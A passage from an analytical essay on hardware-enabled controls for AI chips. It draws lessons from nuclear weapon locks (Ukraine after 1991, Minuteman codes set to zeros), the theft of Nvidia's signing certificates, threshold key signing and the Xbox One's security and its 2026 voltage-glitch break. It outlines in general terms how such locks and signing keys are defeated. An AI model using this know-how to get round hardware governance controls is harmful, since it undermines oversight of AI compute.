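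Building controls into chips also makes mistakes harder to correct. Ansari notes that if an encryption method built into a chip's circuits becomes obsolete, engineers have to replace the chip. Rules can become obsolete too. One proposal would limit the speed of connections between chips to stop anyone combining enough of them to train a leading model. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are well short of the frontier, but a speed limit built into chips today might be pointless by the time most data centres had them.

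Supporters of hardware controls share some of this caution. CNAS, which wants to introduce controls in stages, warns that rushing them could force a bad compromise between security and usability. CSIS wants the standards institute NIST to review feasibility before the government requires any chip-level control. Testing takes time, though, and buyers may no longer depend on American chips by the time the controls are ready. This is a reason to fund the research now, but it doesn't justify requiring an untested off-switch.

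### How a sound control can disappear

A control can disappear without anyone breaking it. Buyers can refuse the chip, the maker can drop the feature from its next model, or a government can repeal the requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, even though, according to Ansari, the order had shown that such reporting was administratively workable.

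A control that depends on the maker's cooperation is especially easy to repeal. The maker can sign an update that removes the check, and every chip will accept it as genuine. With a location check, the operator can turn off the servers, and the chips will keep working.

An expiring licence causes more trouble, because if a future government closed the licensing office without making other arrangements, honest customers' chips would stop working too. Buyers would want a guaranteed way to keep their chips running without the office, such as a permanent licence held in reserve. Whoever kept that licence would have to protect it from smugglers.

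## Has a nuclear lock faced a state determined to open it?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, puts the total at about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers, plus several thousand shorter-range tactical weapons. Only Russia and the United States had more. The last strategic warheads left for Russia in 1996, so for more than four years a country with missile factories and nuclear scientists had weapons that only Moscow could launch.

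Ukraine is the closest any case has come to testing a nuclear lock against a state that already has the weapon. The troops guarding the Soviet weapons there joined Ukraine's army, so the locks no longer had the loyal guards that protect American ones.

### What Ukraine had and what Moscow kept

The missiles carried 1,240 warheads, according to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a history based on Ukrainian and American archives and interviews. Most of the other strategic warheads were for the bombers' cruise missiles. In April 1992, President Leonid Kravchuk claimed "administrative control" of these forces. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) distinguishes this from operational control. Ukraine paid and supervised the troops, but Moscow kept the power to launch.

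Ukraine also guarded the warheads in storage. Mariana Budjeryn wrote in her 2022 book on the country's disarmament that Moscow controlled the three main storage sites. Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, disagreed in *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a published discussion of her book. Ukrainian officials had told him in 1993 that their own personnel ran the sites, and retired Russian officers later confirmed it. Budjeryn accepted the correction, citing a book by a general who had commanded one of the missile divisions.

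Moscow kept the codes. According to De Andreis and Calogero, launching a Soviet intercontinental missile required a 12-digit key from the top leadership, and the system locked the crew out after three wrong tries. If only one key was valid, a crew guessing at random had a three-in-a-trillion chance of finding it before the lockout. The system also reported unauthorised attempts to a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles.

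Russia also serviced the warheads. *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow journal, notes that emergency maintenance had to take place at the manufacturer's site, and Ukraine had no warhead factory.

Moscow withdrew the tactical weapons without waiting to see whether their locks would hold. General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate responsible for warheads, later wrote that Russia's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with PALs until 1993. In the 2025 discussion, Polina Sinovets infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had no PALs, or that Russian officials could not be sure they had them. When Kravchuk suspended the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed in place. The transfers soon resumed, and the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine by early May.

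RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that Ukrainian civilian officials near a large storage base in the Ivano-Frankivsk region called the removal a mistake. But parts of the military still answered to Moscow, and officers obeyed their commanders.

### Blocking a launch, ordering one and rebuilding a warhead

People arguing about whether Ukraine "controlled" its weapons often confuse three abilities: stopping someone else from launching a missile, launching it, and rebuilding the warhead as part of one's own arsenal.

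Kravchuk mainly wanted to stop launches, because he feared that Russia might fire missiles from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. He asked for a "blocking button", but at a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council in April 1992, the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a Russian launch order unless Kravchuk gave him the code.

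This veto depended on one general's loyalty, and no crisis ever tested it. De Andreis and Calogero point out that the host government could also have blocked a launch more crudely, by parking a truck on the roof of a missile silo.

Ukraine could not order a launch. Its officials told American diplomats that missiles would fly only with Kravchuk's approval. That sounds as if he shared the launch authority, but Budjeryn thinks they were describing the same spoken code. Kravchuk could withhold his consent, though only the Russian president had the equipment and the code to authorise a launch.

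Rebuilding a warhead for Ukraine's own use would have been a much bigger step, because it meant making the weapon fully independent of Russia. Ukraine would have had to defeat whatever protection the warhead contained, then maintain the warhead and eventually replace it. Ukraine mined uranium but could not enrich it, and it had no plant for making warheads. Its engineers could probably have filled these gaps with enough time and money, but breaking the codes alone would still have left the country with an arsenal that was wearing out.

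### How long Ukraine would have needed

In 1993, TIME reported that senior Russian officers believed Ukraine was "going all out" to break the launch codes and would need six months to a year. The magazine did not name the officers or explain how they arrived at the figure. The officers had a clear interest in making the danger sound urgent, because Moscow wanted Western governments to press Ukraine to hand over the weapons. TIME also said there was little doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, but in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up its weapons.

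*Ukraine's nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) gives a longer estimate, from unnamed "Western analysts", that Ukraine could have broken the codes and taken full operational control within 12 to 18 months. The article, which the Ukrainian outlet published after Russia's full-scale invasion, argues that Washington was wrong to push for disarmament. That argument is stronger if Ukraine could soon have used the weapons it gave up.

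Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of 6 to 18 months, citing two 1993 works, by Martin DeWing and William Kincade. DeWing and Kincade may be the Western analysts Euromaidan Press refers to, although it does not say so. Kincade called the arsenal a "hollow threat, wasting asset" in his title, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate what Ukraine could do with it.

The estimates also measure different things. The Russian officers meant the time needed to decipher the codes, while the Western analysts meant the time needed to gain full operational control, which could take longer even if both groups agreed about the locks. Both figures are forecasts by outsiders, not results from an actual attempt, and the Russian officers, who knew the locks best, also had the strongest motive to raise the alarm.

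Ukraine had enough time if the forecasts were right. Kravchuk claimed administrative control in April 1992 and agreed in January 1994, 21 months later, to give up the warheads. Even on the longest estimate, a programme begun in April 1992 would have finished before the deal. Since Ukraine never gained control, either the forecasts were too optimistic or nobody seriously tried.

### Whether anyone tried

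Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine's leaders never seriously pursued control. Kravchuk told them this, as did Yuriy Kostenko, the minister who led the parliamentary group most reluctant to disarm. General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the General Staff, said that nobody had ever asked his staff to develop options for taking control of the strategic forces.

These men were speaking more than twenty years later, and Kravchuk had his own decision to defend. Kostenko is more persuasive because he had argued that Ukraine was already a nuclear state and so had less reason to play down its ambitions. The documents also suggest that Ukraine's main technical interest was in preventing launches. In April 1992, parliament ordered the development of "technical means" to ensure that nobody could use the weapons from Ukrainian territory.

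Some evidence suggests, however, that Ukraine did consider having its own nuclear deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists says that Ukraine at first announced that it intended to gain operational control of the strategic weapons. In 2025 Sinovets, citing her interview with Kravchuk, wrote that he had apparently been interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency studied the cost of building a Ukrainian missile control system, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory. The agency's former director recalled an estimate of $3 billion.

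According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, the Russian military and the CIA also reported Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993. They found these reports hard to corroborate and hard to distinguish from deliberate Russian efforts to raise the alarm. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, by Budjeryn and Matthew Bunn, repeats the reports but cites the earlier paper, so it is not a second source.

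Sinovets and Budjeryn cite DeWing's work for how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control, not as evidence that anyone sought it, so it does not settle the matter either. Budjeryn was also unable to obtain the records of Ukraine's defence ministry, where evidence of a secret programme would most likely be. The best reading of the public evidence is that Ukraine explored the cost of becoming a nuclear power and may have probed the command system, but did not make a sustained effort to defeat the locks. Budjeryn and Sinovets write in *Denuclearization Again?*, published by War on the Rocks, that Ukraine could have taken direct control of parts of the arsenal "had it chosen to do so".

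### How Moscow and Washington used the time

A lock that would fail after a year can still be valuable if the issuer can make good use of the delay. Russia and the United States had several ways to make the weapons less attractive to Ukraine before it could have taken control of them.

Maintenance was one problem for Ukraine. Kravchuk worried about the toxic fuel in the older missiles and said that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles". The foreign ministry expected the warheads to reach the end of their service life within 5 to 10 years, and calculated that reprocessing their nuclear material would then cost $400 million to $500 million a year. Ukraine had some leverage over Russia because its factories serviced Russian missiles, but it could not quickly replace the Russian warhead plants. A holder of AI chips would depend less on the manufacturer, since a data centre can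 run for years without sending its chips back.

Ukraine also depended on the governments that wanted it to disarm. Russia supplied the fuel for nuclear power stations that produced about 30 percent of Ukraine's energy. Western governments warned that keeping the weapons would leave Ukraine isolated, and its economy was shrinking fast. In the earlier calculation of when breaking a control is worthwhile, Ukraine had a great deal to lose if caught and could hardly have hidden a programme that size.

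De Andreis and Calogero report that making aid conditional on disarmament failed, so in October 1993 the United States signed aid agreements before Ukraine had ratified the relevant treaties. In January 1994, Kravchuk, President Clinton and President Yeltsin agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel worth an estimated $1 billion for the uranium inside them. The United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles and bombers, and Ukraine would receive security assurances, which Russia violated when it seized Crimea in 2014.

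The exchange went in stages, so neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. By autumn 1994, Ukraine had shipped 360 warheads and Russia had provided 100 tonnes of fuel. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that December as a state without nuclear weapons.

The locks probably helped by ruling out a quick seizure. Ukraine would have had to work on the weapons for months while it depended on both Moscow and Washington. But Ukraine might have made much the same deal if the strategic weapons had been unlocked. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukrainian leaders rarely thought of the weapons as a deterrent and mostly wanted compensation and security guarantees in exchange for them. The tactical weapons may have lacked PALs, but Budjeryn doubts that this would have changed the decision.

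### Soviet locks and American ones

Even if Ukraine had broken a Soviet lock, this would not have shown that an American PAL could be broken the same way. Soviet devices varied. De Andreis and Calogero cite a Russian source who said that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical blocking devices or none at all. The 12-digit key governed the launch of a missile, so it was more like the American launch-control system than a lock buried inside a warhead.

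Sinovets and Budjeryn quote Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied American and Soviet systems, as calling the Soviet PALs on the cruise missiles in Ukraine "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Some of his knowledge was second-hand, because his work on Soviet safeguards, including Blair (1992), drew on interviews with former officers of the Soviet rocket forces. His judgement is very different from Stein and Feaver's claim about the best-protected American weapons.

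The Soviet designers had also prepared for different threats. De Andreis and Calogero quote a 1991 Harvard study in which Kurt Campbell and colleagues accepted that the system allowed for insanity, terrorism and perhaps a minor mutiny, but thought it "stretches credulity to the breaking point" to suppose that the designers had also planned for a republic seceding. Ukraine also had a factory that had made command equipment for Soviet missiles, including devices to block unauthorised access, so it had experience making the kind of control it would have to defeat.

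### What an untested record can prove

How much the absence of known defeats says about nuclear locks depends on how often a capable state has tried to open one. If the chance that anyone has made a determined attempt is *q*, and the chance that such an attempt succeeds is *s*, then the chance that nobody has succeeded is

1 − *qs*

If nobody has tried, *q* is zero and the result is 1 whatever the value of *s*. A clean record is then certain whether the lock is good or bad, so it is not evidence of the lock's quality.

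A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose a lock is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a determined state would open a strong one 5 percent of the time and a weak one 90 percent of the time.

| What is known about attempts | Chance that the lock is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One determined attempt, which failed | 90% |
| One determined attempt and no reported success, but half of all successes stay secret | 64% |
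| Only a 10% chance that anyone tried, and no success | 52% |

The nuclear record is closest to the last two rows. Determined attempts may never have happened, and a state that succeeded would have good reasons to keep quiet. The record therefore only slightly supports the view that the locks would hold.

So far, no one has set off a stolen or inherited nuclear weapon. That is better evidence about the whole arrangement of guards, codes, maintenance and diplomacy than about the lock alone. The lock may have helped by discouraging people from trying, so the lack of attempts does not count against it. But a lock can discourage people just by looking strong, and that would not help against a state that tried anyway.

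Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited strategic missiles, and Kazakhstan had more than a thousand warheads. Both agreed to give up these weapons with less resistance than Ukraine, so neither case provides evidence of how the locks would have stood up to an attack.

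## Do the people in charge keep the lock working?

Moscow kept the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine from the people who held the missiles, but until 1977 the crews of American Minuteman missiles apparently needed no secret code. The Minuteman is a long-range nuclear missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos, and a two-person crew launches it from a buried control centre. A panel there had eight small wheels for dialling in a code. Bruce Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, said the wheels were always set to 00000000.

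### Eight zeros

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes a conversation with Robert McNamara, secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the missiles got locks, which he considered essential for preventing an unauthorised launch. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had installed the locks and then set all their codes to zeros. "Who the hell authorized that?" McNamara asked. According to Blair, the launch checklist even required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit.

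The story reached a wide audience in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, the military answered that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Enabling makes the missile ready to respond to a launch command, which the crew then gives by turning two keys.

Blair (2015) responded with page references to Air Force manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 shows the panel with all eight wheels at zero and calls this the setting "under normal conditions". In its launch checklist, a crew member enables the missiles by turning a switch, and no step tells him to enter a code first. The March 1978 edition gives a different normal setting, P7P7P7P7P7P7, and adds a step for the crew to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

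The zeros in the 1973 manual prove little by themselves, because they could have been a resting position that the crew replaced with a secret code in wartime, as the 1978 setting was. The checklists are stronger evidence, since instructions for launching a nuclear missile would hardly leave out the code if the crew had to enter one. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, which says the command needed to remove "the launch enable code" from the control centres, so the code was evidently there.

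The Air Force's denial may still be true in a narrow sense. The 1973 manual says turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that transmitted the enable command. If the panel stored that code, the missiles may have received something other than eight zeros. But a different code would not have made them more secure, because the crew could still send it by turning a switch. Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) quotes nuclear proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who reviewed Blair's information and agreed that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards.

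The Minuteman case shows that the people operating a coded control could neutralise it for years without the secretary of defense finding out. It is not evidence that anyone set the permissive action links (PALs) on bombs in Europe to zeros. Blair's column calls the Minuteman locks PALs, but Bellovin points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that they were part of the launch system.

### A code that let the crew sleep

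In 1977 SAC installed new panels that did not contain the code. Headquarters would send it as part of a launch order, and the crew would dial it in. Without the code, turning the keys would not launch the missiles. Blair calls this the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch.

Blair had pressed the Air Force to activate the locks since leaving it in 1974, and in 1977 he published an article with Garry Brewer about terrorists seizing nuclear weapons. Bellovin credits him with the change. SAC's history gives a more mundane explanation. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, so each crew would be on duty more often. To compensate, it decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift.

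Letting one officer sleep conflicted with the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. SAC needed another way to restrain the officer who was awake, so it removed the code from the room. Blair's campaign may have helped, but an article published the same year can hardly have started the programme, because SAC had to design and order new panels for 1,000 missiles. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had ignored it.

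The two keys were weak protection if one of the crew was asleep. They were several metres apart, and the crew had to turn them within a few seconds of each other, so one person could not reach both in time. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin says he has read that every launch officer worked out how to turn both keys alone, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling a string tied to the spoon while turning the other. The story is second-hand, but the trick sounds feasible, though it would not give the officer a code kept elsewhere.

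According to Commonplace Facts, the Air Force told Congress that two separate control centres have to command a launch. If this was already so in the early 1970s, a rogue officer would also have needed an accomplice in another centre. But SAC's history says that each centre had an "independent launch capability" before the change, which suggests that this safeguard was weaker then.

### Always and never

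SAC preferred a lock that every crew could open because a code sent from headquarters might not arrive, leaving the crew unable to carry out a launch order. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use, and never at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never problem, because a measure that helps with one requirement often interferes with the other.

Suppose the locks reduced the chance of an unauthorised launch from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100,000, but after a Soviet attack the unlock code would fail to reach one control centre in ten. In a force of 1,000 missiles, about 100 would then stay locked when they were needed. A president might gladly accept that trade-off, but a general whose job was to guarantee retaliation might not.

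It is also much easier to test whether weapons will work when ordered than whether they will stay locked without a valid order. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* mentions regular exercises that test the response to orders, including simulated Minuteman launches twice a year. These exercises would reveal a code that failed to arrive. A lock set to zeros would never cause such a failure, so a force that ran only these exercises would have no reason to suspect the lock. To find the problem, an inspector would have to ask a crew to enable a missile without a valid order.

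Politics made the generals more reluctant. Bellovin writes that many of them thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted the military.

### Years late in Europe

Kennedy's advisers had expected the weapons in Europe to have PALs by August 1964. In 1974, fighting broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey. According to a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, the secretary of defense then learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons.

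Fitting the remaining PALs took another two years, and about half of the locks in Europe were still the old mechanical kind in 1981. So for most of the period that people now cite as a success for PALs, many weapons had a weak lock or none.

Generals in Europe accepted the locks because locked weapons could be stationed near the front line. The locks also reduced the danger that a junior officer about to be overrun would use a weapon out of desperation. SAC gained no such advantage from a lock on the Minuteman launch panel, because the silos were on American soil. The lock became attractive to SAC once it allowed the command to cut staff. In both cases, the operators cooperated when the lock made their own work easier, after a presidential order had failed to make them do so.

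### What a second person can do

A coded lock checks only the number, so the right code opens it even if the person entering it is drunk or acting under threat. A colleague in the same room may notice the problem, and can call for help or refuse to turn the second key.

Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would launch a missile without orders, and that the Air Force pairs officers at random. The chance that both members of a crew would do so is

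10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. As with the two safety switches inside a warhead, multiplying is valid only if the causes are independent. One officer may persuade or threaten the other, or wait until he falls asleep.

Screening is supposed to remove unreliable people before they reach the keys, but it misses some. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* describes a 2014 investigation that found 11 missile officers had used cocaine and ecstasy. It also uncovered cheating in the monthly exams that officers had to pass, and by the end the Air Force had decertified 92 officers. Screening had failed to keep them away from the missiles, and no lock would have detected the problem, but their superiors could still take them off duty.

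Blair also cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were deliberate violations of safety rules, but others were mechanical failures, so the total is a poor measure of how many people could not be trusted.

Keeping a code secret also takes continual work, much more than leaving the wheels at zero. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force now changes the Minuteman launch codes every year. Technicians have to visit the launch sites to do this, and a visit requires extra guards and can last up to 20 hours.

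### The people who have the code

A coded lock does not stop someone who has the code. Bellovin notes that senior officers had access to the missile codes, so the new panels restrained launch crews but not their commanders.

Codes also reach more people in wartime. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised any, and warns that the danger grows after a first limited strike, when some crews already have their codes.

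The president is at the top of the chain, and the locks exist to enforce the president's orders. Jacobson (2018) notes in *Q&A* that no Cabinet member can curb a president's authority to order a nuclear strike. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) wanted major changes to constrain a president who tried to start a nuclear war without apparent cause. Better locks would not constrain such a president, because they would open as readily for a reckless order as for a justified one.

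### Who signs the licences for AI chips

A licence scheme for AI chips would give some people a similar power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a possible design in which the chip checks the issuer's signature on each licence, using a public key in memory that nobody can alter. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its chips.

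*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. A law may say that a regulator decides which chips can run, but if a contractor keeps the key, its staff can decide too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) envisages many parties that might set a chip's rules, from its owner to a group of states.

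*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits on each chip. In the main version, the circuits contain only public keys, so the most valuable target is the private key on the issuer's premises. A thief who gets it can write valid licences for every chip that accepts that key, without opening any of them.

Petrie would also wire the public key permanently into the circuit so that attackers cannot replace it. But this makes a theft of the matching private key harder to repair, because the issuer cannot update existing chips to reject the stolen key.

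### What thieves took from Nvidia

In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, the company confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information. The leaked files contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to check that a program comes from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that researchers soon found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature, including a password-stealing tool.

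Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows could still accept them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explains that Microsoft had looser rules for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Microsoft made this exception to keep old devices working. It could have blocked the stolen certificates, but Tom's Hardware warned that this might also disable some genuine Nvidia drivers.

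These certificates were for signing Windows software, so the thieves could not use them to write licences for AI chips. The theft is still a warning about how companies look after signing keys. Lapsus$ was a loose group that included teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers' Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023), and a hostile intelligence service would have far more resources. The certificates' expiry dates also gave less protection than they appeared to. A licensing office would face similar pressure to make exceptions, for example from a customer whose chips had been offline for months.

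Lapsus$ also threatened to publish the stolen files unless Nvidia removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The group was trying to defeat an embedded control by pressuring Nvidia, which could lift the limit without anyone having to attack a card.

### Keeping the signing key safe

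Petrie recommends storing the signing keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices like the ones that protect bank PINs. The module signs licences without revealing the key, so a thief who copies the issuer's files does not get the key. But someone who takes over the computer connected to the module may still be able to make it sign licences. Anderson's students got secrets out of the IBM 4758 in a similar way.

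*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that designers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, including using such modules and having leading outside experts run attack tests.

Petrie also suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If the issuer divides a million chips into 200 batches of 5,000, one stolen key exposes 5,000 chips instead of all of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody can buy up a batch sabotaged at the factory. Random selection would also limit the damage from a stolen key, because a smuggler with 10,000 chips could unlock only about 50 of them with it. This protection fails if the issuer keeps all 200 keys in the same vault and a thief gets in.

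A third precaution is to require several people to sign, so that one dishonest or careless person cannot issue a licence alone, but this also increases the danger of losing the key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study this kind of problem, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee lost his part and the association had to run the election again, this time requiring only two of the three parts.

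The earlier example of five governments sharing control covered only theft. Suppose each trustee has an independent 5 percent chance of having their part of a key stolen, as in that example, and the same chance of losing it. The table shows how the rule affects both risks.

| Parts needed to sign | Chance that nobody can sign | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
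| Three of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three parts gives the best protection against theft, but makes loss almost three times as likely as with a single trustee. Losing the private key would be much worse for a chip whose public key is permanent than for an election, which can be repeated. Petrie warns that the chips would never work again and therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives a thief another copy to steal.

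Even a short interruption could matter. In February 2020, IANA, which looks after the master key for the internet's address system, found a fault in a safe holding its signing hardware. IANA said the delay would not interrupt the service (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Davies (2020) then announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe after an effort that began the previous morning. The signing went ahead about three days late.

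Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give the issuer time to fix a licensing failure. But in that design, a chip's remaining allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A power cut during a licensing failure would therefore stop a data centre at once, even if its licences had days left.

Having several signers makes coercion harder, because a blackmailer must threaten enough of them to reach the required number. If they work in different countries, no single government can order them all to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar safeguard for the factories that would make the chips' security processors. Each major bloc of countries would keep a representative on site, and staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. This resembles the missile force's two-person rule and screening, except that the people watching each other would represent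 rival governments.

The signers may also weaken the control even if nobody robs or blackmails them. Frequent renewals are a nuisance, and customers will blame the licensing office for every outage. The office could avoid complaints by issuing ten-year licences, much like leaving the lock's wheels at 00000000. The chips would still check every signature, so ministers might believe the control was working. An auditor could detect the problem by checking the expiry dates and asking a data centre to try running a chip without a licence.

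## Why some locked consumer devices lasted years and others weeks

Unlike a missile crew, which works under orders and inspection, the owner of a consumer device has unsupervised access to it. But that access alone doesn't determine how quickly a lock fails. Nvidia's first lock on cryptocurrency mining lasted less than a month, while the Xbox One, which Microsoft launched in November 2013, had no public hardware break until March 2026.

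Both locks restrict the use of a device, so they are a better guide than disc copy protection to how a lock on an AI chip might fare.

### A console designed against its owner

Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the Xbox One's security, gave the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) almost six years after the console launched. He said that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games.

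An attendee's account, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), explains that Chen's team treated the owner as the attacker. They trusted only the main processor chip, because its circuits were so fine that altering them would cost too much. They assumed the owner could read or replace everything else, including the hard drive and memory, and tamper with every pin connecting the chip to the rest of the console.

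The chip therefore encrypts games before storing them in memory. A small security processor checks each program before it starts, and each secret key is available only during the stage of start-up that needs it. The chip also contains fuses, tiny links that it can permanently burn. They prevent an owner from reinstalling an old version of the system with a known flaw.

Chen aimed to make an attack on the console cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible. Few people would pay more than that to avoid buying games. The target is hard to meet through research costs alone. If a workshop spent $10 million finding a break and sold it to a million owners, the research would add only $10 to each sale, so nearly all of the $600 has to come from the work of opening each console.

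3mdeb also reports that Chen described a group who bought several Xboxes, scraped the chip away layer by layer and worked out where to drill to defeat its protections. Even if these were Xbox Ones, this would not contradict his claim that nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy, because drilling into chips costs far more than ten games.

Microsoft could also repair most of the system. The abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes several layers of software, each with its own protection, and keys that change between versions, so breaking one version doesn't let someone decrypt the next. Microsoft cannot change the boot code, the first program the security processor runs, because the factory builds it permanently into the silicon.

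The arrangement was tested publicly in July 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released a software exploit for the Xbox One and its successors. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, the exploit gave owners full control of the part of the system that runs apps but did not let them play pirated games. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) shows that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and withdrew the app the exploit relied on within about a month.

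The games were less secure. Researchers in the same group used a flaw in one game to copy others off the console, and when Microsoft blocked their method, they found another. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, says enthusiasts later got one of the copied games to run on a PC. By 2024, people could copy games off the Xbox One as files, although the console still would not run unapproved games.

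### What the first hardware break took

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to take control of the Xbox One's boot code. He used voltage glitching, which cuts the power to a chip for a tiny fraction of a second so that it skips or misreads an instruction. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the attack needs two glitches during start-up. The first leaves a memory protection switched off, and the second makes the chip run the attacker's code.

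Each disturbance works about once in a hundred tries, so the chance that both work in the same start-up is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. That would be a respectable failure rate for an accident. An attacker, however, can restart the console as often as he likes. After *n* attempts, his chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is 63 percent after 10,000 attempts and 95 percent after 30,000. If each attempt took one second, 30,000 would take a little over eight hours. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* mentions estimates as low as one success in a million, but even a million one-second attempts would take less than twelve days.

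A nuclear weapon with a Category F lock would have disabled itself long before then. A console can hardly disable itself that way, because ordinary power cuts also interrupt start-up. Microsoft did add random delays to make the attack harder to time, and checks meant to detect interference.

Gaasedelen spent most of his effort finding the right moments. He could not observe the boot code directly, so he built his own instruments and inferred what the chip was doing from faint signs such as its power use. Finding reliable timings took from 100,000 to several million restarts. Schneier, who in 1999 had called tamperproof hardware largely a myth, described the result as "an impressive feat" in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

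Now that the method is known, another owner can skip most of the research but still has to solder equipment to the console's main circuit board. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build a small add-on chip that automates the timing. The chip would make the attack easier to repeat, but still much more trouble than downloading a program.

Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X. The most likely reason is that Microsoft strengthened the later hardware. *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides (Weston, 2018), lists glitch protection among the Xbox One X's features. A Hacker News comment says the early consoles did not have the more advanced protection enabled, but adds that Gaasedelen thinks an attacker might be able to glitch that protection too.

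Microsoft cannot fix the original Xbox One with an update, because the flaw is in permanent code and in how the chip responds to a loss of power. But the company had fixed its newer consoles years before anyone demonstrated the attack. The original model was also obsolete by 2026, so the lock had held for as long as piracy could do Microsoft much harm.

### Whether anyone was trying

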